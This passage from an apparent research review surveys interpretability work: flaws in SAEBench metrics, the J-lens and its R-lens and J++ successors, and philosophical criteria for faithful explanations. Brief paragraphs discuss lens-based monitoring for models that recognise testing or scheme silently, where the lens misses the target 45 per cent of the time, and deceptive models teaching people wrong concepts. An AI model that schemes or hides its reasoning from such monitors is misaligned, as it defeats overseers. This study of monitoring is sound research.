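One of the benchmark's co-authors has since found serious faults in it. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) repeated the evaluations on the same SAE, tracked the scores during training, and checked some of the evaluations on artificial data with 16,384 known true features. Two of the metrics, SCR and TPP, failed. When the tests removed 500 features, both scores fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. With 50 features removed, TPP averaged 0.094 on one SAE, but two single runs had to differ by about 0.083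 for the difference to be meaningful. Chanin concludes that nobody should use either metric to evaluate SAEs.

SCR and TPP are two of the five evaluations on which Matryoshka scored best, so the case for it now depends on the other three. Of those, RAVEL's overall score barely changed between repeats, while single-feature probing was noisier. Chanin did not audit the third, absorption, which measures one specific fault rather than general quality. The noise also weakens the benchmark's main finding somewhat, because a noisy score will often diverge from reconstruction error even when both track the same underlying quality.

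Chanin found that the metrics broadly agreed when the SAEs were very different, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, but hardly agreed when the SAEs were similar (0.08). SAEBench can therefore help researchers choose between designs but is of little use for making small adjustments to one. The most reliable of the newer metrics was a version of sparse probing enlarged from five datasets to 113, but it still distinguished between SAEs less consistently than reconstruction error did.

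### Where sparse autoencoders stand

SAEs are still a standard tool, but they are useful for fewer purposes than it seemed in 2024. Simpler baselines beat them on several of SAEBench's own tasks. A researcher who has labelled examples of a concept can often do better with a classifier trained directly on the activations. SAEs remain useful mainly for finding concepts that nobody has thought to label.

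*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) adds evidence to the dispute about whether networks need unpacking at all. Earlier work had mostly looked at what activates neurons, but Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the Gospel of John. The neuron responds to two unrelated subjects, but its output is simple to describe. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. Their results support Cammarata, though Shone and Dunlap still count SAEs among the field's main tools.

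To read the neurons' outputs, Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens, the method that Ayonrinde set out to improve in 2026.

### How the J-lens works

A lens is, loosely, anything that turns a model's activations into something a person can read, usually a ranked list of words, as mischief explains in *The Logit Lens Zoo* (2026). The simplest, the logit lens, applies the model's final output step to activations from an early layer, skipping the layers in between. *J-Space* gives the example of asking a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model has to identify the animal as a spider before it can answer "eight", so a good lens should show "spider" in the middle layers even though the word is not in the answer.

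*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* gives a general reason to expect such intermediate words. Solving a problem with several steps requires intermediate results, which must pass through the activations that connect one layer to the next.

The logit lens ignores everything that later layers do to the activations. The J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced, estimates it. For a given layer ℓ, it measures how a small change in the activations *h* would change the activations at the final layer. The answer is a table of numbers called a Jacobian, and the J-lens averages it over many texts and positions. The replication *jspace-lenses* gives the formula as

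$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

where *t* is the position of a token, *t′* is the same position or a later one, and *W_U* is the model's own table for turning final activations into scores for words. Because of the averaging, the list contains words that the activations tend to promote across many contexts. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) accordingly stresses that a pattern linked to a word can be active when the model is not producing that word.

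Attempts to reproduce the J-lens results have had mixed success. Neel Nanda replicated some of the findings on an openly available model, in a commentary that Anthropic published alongside others by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. But *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports that the older logit lens outperformed the J-lens at all 11 tested layers of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium. Both models are tiny by current standards, so the J-lens may only work well on larger ones.

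### From the R-lens to the J++ lens

Even on large models, the J-lens is poor at early layers, where it often returns word fragments and strings of dots. The Jacobian calculation works backwards from the last layer, and errors can build up along the way. *R-Lens: Making J-Lens More Faithful on Early Layers* reduces these errors by treating certain terms as constants during the calculation. One such term is the number by which a layer divides its activations to keep them at a standard size. The method leaves the model's output unchanged and adds negligible computation.

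With the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens shows "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens doesn't show it until layer 14. To test whether the models use what the lens finds, the developers removed the direction for the intermediate word from the activations on 30 questions of this kind. On nearly all the models, accuracy fell much further when they removed the R-lens direction than when they removed the J-lens one. The R-lens had no advantage in readouts on the smallest models, and its advantage was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters.

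Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++ lens keeps the R-lens's change to the backward calculation and adds two more. The most important is a new way of averaging Jacobians. The J-lens weights every position in the text equally, including some with very noisy Jacobians. The J++ lens instead groups similar activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster and combines them using learned weights, which in practice mostly discard the clusters that give poor readouts. The second change filters meaningless tokens out of the final list. Each layer still has a single table, so researchers can use the J++ lens wherever they used the J-lens.

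Ayonrinde and Lindsey tested the lenses on models with 9 to 284 billion parameters, using tasks with a known intermediate word. They measured recall@10, the share of these words that appear in the top ten of the readout. The J++ lens scored 55.2 per cent, the R-lens 37.7 per cent and the J-lens 35.7 per cent. In one example, the model has to get from the prompt to "heart" and then to "four chambers". The J++ lens found "heart" at layer 24 and the J-lens found it at layer 40.

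The R-lens beat the J-lens by only two points on this test, so most of the improvement probably comes from the clusters and the filter. The headline figures combine these two effects. Discarding bad clusters changes what the lens extracts from the activations, whereas filtering junk out of a list moves the remaining words up, which can raise recall@10 even if the extraction is no better.

The text used to fit a lens is another source of uncertainty. *Sparse Readout Prism* shows that two lenses that differ only in this text can give different words for the same activations. The J++ lens may be more sensitive to the choice of text than the J-lens, because its clusters and weights are also fitted. Anthropic's interpretability team asks readers to treat everything in its October update, including the J++ lens, as preliminary.

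Ayonrinde and Lindsey hope that better lenses will help to monitor models, for example by revealing that a model has recognised that it is being tested, or is scheming without saying so. This would be much harder than the tasks they measured. In the "heart" example the researchers knew which word to look for, and a monitor often would not. Recall@10 also does not penalise the other nine words on the list, so it does not measure how many false alarms a monitor would raise. Even when the right word was known in advance, the J++ lens missed it 45 per cent of the time.

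## Philosophical arguments: what makes an explanation of a network good

SAEs and lenses give researchers lists of features and words, which may not amount to explanations. The *Strange Science* papers examine what else an explanation of a network needs. *The Strange Science of Interpretability*, the LessWrong post that announced the first two papers, points out that other fields have already studied many of the same problems. Neuroscientists ask what it takes for neural activity to represent something, philosophers of science ask what makes a causal explanation useful, and social scientists study how people learn from explanations.

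*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that unexamined assumptions about good explanations can influence which parts of a network researchers choose to study. Neurons and other obvious parts often have no clear role, so researchers look for more abstract ones.

### The explanation inside the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the Explanatory View Hypothesis, which holds that a network contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour and that researchers can extract it. On the traditional view, a network is a black box that generalises from examples, and a user can trust it only because of its track record.

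Ayonrinde and Jaburi start their argument from compression. One equation and a starting point can reproduce a very long table of a pendulum's positions. The world has many such regularities, so training data contains them too, and a network can succeed on new data only by learning some of them. They call the ideal account of a network's behaviour, in terms of the structure it has learned, its "ur-explanation". They accept that some networks memorise answers or rely on faulty shortcuts, and that the ur-explanation of such a network is not very interesting.

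An explanation is explanatorily faithful to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation. In practice, an explanation *E* has to reproduce what the network computes at every layer:

$$s_i(d) \approx x_i(d) \quad \text{for each layer } i \text{ and each input } d \text{ in } D$$

Here *xᵢ* stands for the network's activations at layer *i*, *sᵢ* for the activations that *E* implies, and *D* for the data. A weaker standard, behavioural faithfulness, compares only the final outputs. For a network that has learned to add hours on a clock, a lookup table of sums is behaviourally faithful because it gives the same answers. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that such a network turns numbers into rotations, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite that account as one that also matches the network's intermediate steps.

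The definition does not specify how to measure the match or how close it must be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think this is unavoidable, because guaranteeing the safety of a critical system requires more precision than roughly steering a model. Their position is reasonable, but it means two researchers can disagree about whether an explanation is faithful without either having made a mistake.

They also adopt three tests from Jacqueline Harding for whether a pattern of activations represents something, such as the sentiment of a film review. The pattern must carry information about the sentiment. The network must use that information, so that removing it harms performance. The pattern must also be able to misrepresent the sentiment, so that inserting the pattern for positive sentiment into a negative review makes the network more likely to classify it as positive.

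### Four conditions

Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an explanation as mechanistic interpretability only if it meets four conditions.

| Condition | Meaning | Meets it | Fails it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-level | It concerns the network itself, leaving aside the prompts, tools and sampling around it | A circuit, meaning the set of parts inside GPT-2 that supply the right name at the end of a sentence | Reading the reasoning that a chatbot writes out before its answer |
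| Ontic | It refers to things that really exist in the network | The same circuit, whose parts researchers can switch off | Explaining a sudden improvement in training by a hypothetical "efficiency" of circuits |
| Causal-mechanistic | It follows an unbroken chain of causes from input to output | The rotation account of clock arithmetic | Sorting activations into clusters of similar ones |
| Falsifiable | It makes predictions that could prove wrong | The same clusters, which may or may not predict the network's behaviour | A heat map of "important" words with no claim about what would happen without them |

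The heat map is this report's example. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's example of an unfalsifiable explanation is the claim that the seasons change when Zeus feels like it.

By the authors' own grading, the SAEs in Ayonrinde's earlier research supply only part of a causal-mechanistic explanation, because an SAE describes the activations at just one place in a network. The authors use the label only to avoid "calling daffodils tulips", and say that other kinds of interpretability may be just as useful.

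The model-level condition excludes the most in practice. People use whole systems, in which a model may use tools, generate many drafts or work alongside other models. An explanation of the network alone may not explain what such a system does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge this limit, attribute the condition to the way the field happened to develop, and suggest that a separate field could study systems.

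*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that researchers use the words "mechanism", "feature" and "circuit" for different measured quantities, which makes results hard to compare. The four conditions don't specify which quantity a researcher should measure.

### Explanatory optimism

A network may use concepts that people lack. People could learn some of these, but others, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, might remain incomprehensible no matter how well they are explained. If a network relies mostly on alien concepts, researchers cannot explain it even with perfect access to its activations.

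The strong form of the Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of any intelligence that contains explanatory knowledge "within some explanatory complexity class". The weak form is that they can understand most of it. Neither form implies that people already share a network's concepts, and a person might need a long time, memory aids and a very good explanation to understand them. The idea is based on an analogy with general-purpose computers that comes from the physicist David Deutsch. Any such computer can simulate any other, and perhaps any sufficiently capable mind can likewise understand any other mind in its class.

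Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not argue that the principle is true, and call on others to formalise and prove it. It does not currently meet their own standard of falsifiability. Nobody has defined the complexity class, so a defender could claim that any incomprehensible network falls outside it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard at least the weak form of the principle as a precondition for the field, and say that a convincing case against it should make researchers consider changing direction. That is right for anyone who wants a full account of a network, but too strong for some practical aims. To find out whether a model is lying, a researcher only needs to understand the concepts involved in lying, even if most of the model's other concepts are incomprehensible. The principle matters more for science. They argue that if machines start to make discoveries before people do, interpretability could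 turn those discoveries into human knowledge, and that without it people might live in a world built on knowledge that no human understands.

### Choosing between valid explanations

A valid explanation can still be useless. For example, the complete record of a network's arithmetic on an input meets all four conditions and matches every activation exactly, but it is no simpler than the network. Researchers therefore need a further standard, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) try to provide one in *Evaluating Explanations*.

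Jaburi had encountered the problem in earlier work with Wilson Wu and others. Two teams had proposed explanations of how small networks learn group multiplication, which generalizes operations such as addition. Both explanations seemed valid, but they contradicted each other. The Explanatory Virtues Framework is meant to help in such cases by listing properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. It draws on four traditions in the philosophy of science.

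In the Bayesian tradition, a virtue is whatever should raise confidence in an explanation. One such virtue is accuracy, the probability *P*(*x*|*E*) that the explanation gives to the observed data. Its logarithm has two parts:

$$\log P(x|E) = \sum_i \log P(x_i|E) + \log \frac{P(x|E)}{\prod_i P(x_i|E)}$$

The first part, descriptiveness, measures how well the explanation accounts for each observation alone. The second, co-explanation, measures how well it connects the observations. Suppose two neurons are active, and an explanation gives each a 50 per cent chance of being active. If the explanation treats the neurons as unrelated, the chance of seeing both active is 25 per cent and co-explanation is zero. If it has one neuron driving the other, so that they are always active together, the chance is 50 per cent and co-explanation is one bit. Precision, power and unification are the corresponding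 measures for data not yet seen, and they are higher for explanations that make narrow, risky predictions.

Thomas Kuhn's list adds consistency, simplicity and fruitfulness, which is success on new data. The standard example of fruitfulness is the 1919 eclipse, when Arthur Eddington saw starlight bend by the amount Einstein had predicted. Researchers can measure simplicity by the number of parts in an explanation, as L0 does, by its description length, or by the length of the shortest program that generates it.

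From Karl Popper and Deutsch come falsifiability and the requirement that an explanation be hard to vary. The Greeks explained winter by the sadness of the goddess Demeter while her daughter was in the underworld. This is falsifiable, since it implies that winter comes everywhere at once, but a storyteller could swap in other gods without changing the prediction. In the modern explanation, the tilt of the Earth's axis, every detail is needed. Formally, an explanation is hard to vary if no small edit improves the score

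$$hv(E) = \log \mathrm{Acc}(E) - k(E)$$

where Acc is accuracy and *k* is a measure of complexity.

If *k* is a length in bits, this is description length in another form. The first term, with its sign reversed, is the number of bits needed to send the data to someone who already has the explanation, and *k* is the number needed to send the explanation. A higher score means a shorter total message. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rank simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the most important virtues for choosing between explanations, so compression underlies two of their top three.

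The fourth tradition, the nomological one, goes back to Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, who held that a scientific explanation derives an event from a general law. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't require this, but they count an appeal to general laws of neural networks as a virtue.

The framework is less exact than its formulas make it look. Nobody has a standard way to calculate the probability of a set of activations given a paragraph of English, and no program can compute the length of the shortest program that produces a given output for every possible output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi grade real methods using a written rubric with three levels.

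### Grading current methods

SAEs do well on accuracy and falsifiability but only moderately on being hard to vary, because some active features have little effect on the model's output and researchers can always widen the dictionary or allow more active features. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also write that description length "solved three key problems" for SAEs, including the uniqueness of explanations. This overstates the evidence, which was a test on handwritten digits and, for uniqueness, an example with invented frequencies.

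Circuits do better as causal explanations. Researchers want a circuit to behave like the full model, to keep doing so when they remove the same parts from both (completeness), and to contain nothing unnecessary (minimality). These aims conflict, and search algorithms usually find only approximate solutions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's main criticism is that researchers mostly study circuits one at a time. The field has few general laws about which circuits a network will contain, and researchers usually give no extra credit to an explanation that covers two related tasks.

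Compact proofs, the performance guarantees that Gross uses to measure understanding, rank highest. Running the model on every possible input would give its exact accuracy but take an enormous amount of computation. A good explanation allows a proof that needs much less computation and gives a nearly as strong guarantee, so the method favors explanations that are both accurate and simple. But nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger models. Neither author was a neutral judge, since Jaburi had worked on compact proofs and Ayonrinde on SAEs.

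Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend that the field agree on a measure of simplicity, search for general laws, and look for components that explain many behaviours at once. One such component is the induction head, which language models reuse across many tasks. They suggest that without general laws, cataloguing a model's features may be like naming every beetle in an ecosystem without learning anything about how beetles evolved.

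In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues instead propose judging a finding by whether it leads to concrete decisions and interventions outside interpretability research. The virtues framework also includes practical usefulness, as a kind of fruitfulness, but treats it as one sign among several that an explanation is true.

### Teaching people a machine's concepts

Most of these virtues describe how an explanation relates to the network or the data. In *Position: Interpretability Is a Bidirectional Communication Problem*, which ICLR lists as a 2025 workshop oral, Ayonrinde (2025) argues that a good explanation must also be understandable to its recipient and communicated effectively. On this view, current methods focus too much on faithfulness.

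When a network uses a concept that people lack, Ayonrinde proposes "concept enrichment", which means using the network's own representations to teach people new concepts. Describing the concept with the nearest familiar word may lose whatever was new about it. In pre-explanation learning, people learn a concept before they are given an explanation that uses it, much as students learn what momentum is before they study collisions. Mechanistic Socratic explanation is named after Socrates, who taught by question and answer. The wider aim is for people and AI systems to align their concepts so that each understands the other better. Concept enrichment could also test Explanatory Optimism one concept at a time, because a concept that people can learn is not alien.

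*One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (2022) had already argued that designers of decision-support tools should let the human and the machine learn from each other. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose new words that could convey human concepts to machines and machine concepts to people. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) instead requires the model to use concepts whose meaning it shares with the user, which makes communication more reliable but gives up the chance to learn something new.

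Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, want the language model to act as the teacher in a long conversation, adapting to what it infers about the user. A deceptive model could teach people the wrong concepts, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that models do not reliably describe their own reasoning. Lessons that researchers build from a network's internal representations should be harder for the model to manipulate, though researchers would still have to check them.

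Even a well-taught person may not get the explanation they need. *Explanation for Whom?*, presented at ICML in 2026, gives the example of a developer and a regulator who read the same chart and disagree about whether it explains anything, because they have different questions. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's first paper, which partly anticipates this point, the best explanation depends on what the interpreter wants to do with it.

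### Rival explanations and random networks

Ayonrinde and Jaburi assume that a network has one ur-explanation and that researchers can tell when they have come close to it. They defend these assumptions with the "no miracles" argument, which philosophers use to support belief in unobserved things such as electrons. It holds that the success of theories about such things would be a miracle if the theories were badly wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi first apply the argument to networks, which predict new data so well that their internal structure probably reflects the world. They then apply it to explanations of networks. If an explanation predicts a network's activations at every layer, and interventions confirm what those activations represent, the explanation probably resembles the ur-explanation.

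This argument supports the existence of an ur-explanation better than its uniqueness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that ur-explanations are unique, but no step of the argument rules out a second, equally successful one. The version published at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society, has two question marks where the reference to this argument should be.

The second use of the argument also assumes that wrong explanations rarely succeed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) gives reasons to doubt this. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "brain activity" related to emotion because they had not corrected for the number of tests. Méloux and colleagues gave 300 sentences from film reviews to BERT, an older language model, with randomly set weights. A simple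 classifier trained on the activations could still predict, to some extent, whether a review was positive. They also cite studies that found interpretable-looking SAE features and apparently successful causal explanations in random networks.

These findings concern the field's methods in general rather than Ayonrinde and Jaburi's work in particular. The three tests for representation can handle the BERT case, because the random network's activations carry information about sentiment that the network does not use to judge sentiment. The causal results are harder to answer. If a method can fit a convincing causal story to a network that has learned nothing, its success on a trained network is less surprising. Ayonrinde and Jaburi partly foresee this problem and warn that the statistical tests researchers run in practice may be much too weak to establish faithfulness.

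Méloux and colleagues think the deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit a network equally well. In the current version of their paper, they do respond to Ayonrinde and Jaburi by name on this point, accepting the virtues as a legitimate way to narrow the choice but denying that these always leave a single explanation. In small networks, many incompatible circuits remained even after researchers kept only those that were both faithful and minimal. In another example, two minimal explanations were mirror images of each other, so no preference that treats mirror images alike could favor one over the other.

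Explanatory faithfulness suggests a partial reply, although Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not make it. Suppose a network has two identical pathways, either of which is enough to produce the answer. An explanation that mentions only one pathway does not reproduce the activations in the other, so the full explanation must include both. This reply does not help when two explanations cover the same activations but interpret them differently.

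Méloux and colleagues' own solution is to treat an explanation *e* as a simplified model that answers questions about the network, and to measure its average error:

$$\text{error}(e) = \sum_q w_q \, D(N_q, e_q)$$

Here *N* with the subscript *q* is the network's true answer to a question *q*, *e* with the same subscript is the explanation's answer, and *D* measures the difference. The weights *w*, which add up to one, set how much each question matters. If several explanations tie for the lowest error, researchers should report all of them or ask more searching questions. This partly agrees with Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who also make the best explanation depend on the researcher's purpose. The remaining dispute is whether a single ur-explanation lies behind the useful ones.

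An easier remedy for the random-network problem is to run the same method on randomised versions of the network and check that the real one gives a clearly better result. Twenty random versions are enough for a test at the usual 5 per cent level. The virtues rubric has no such check, but compact proofs have a version built in, because nobody can prove that a network performs well when it does not.
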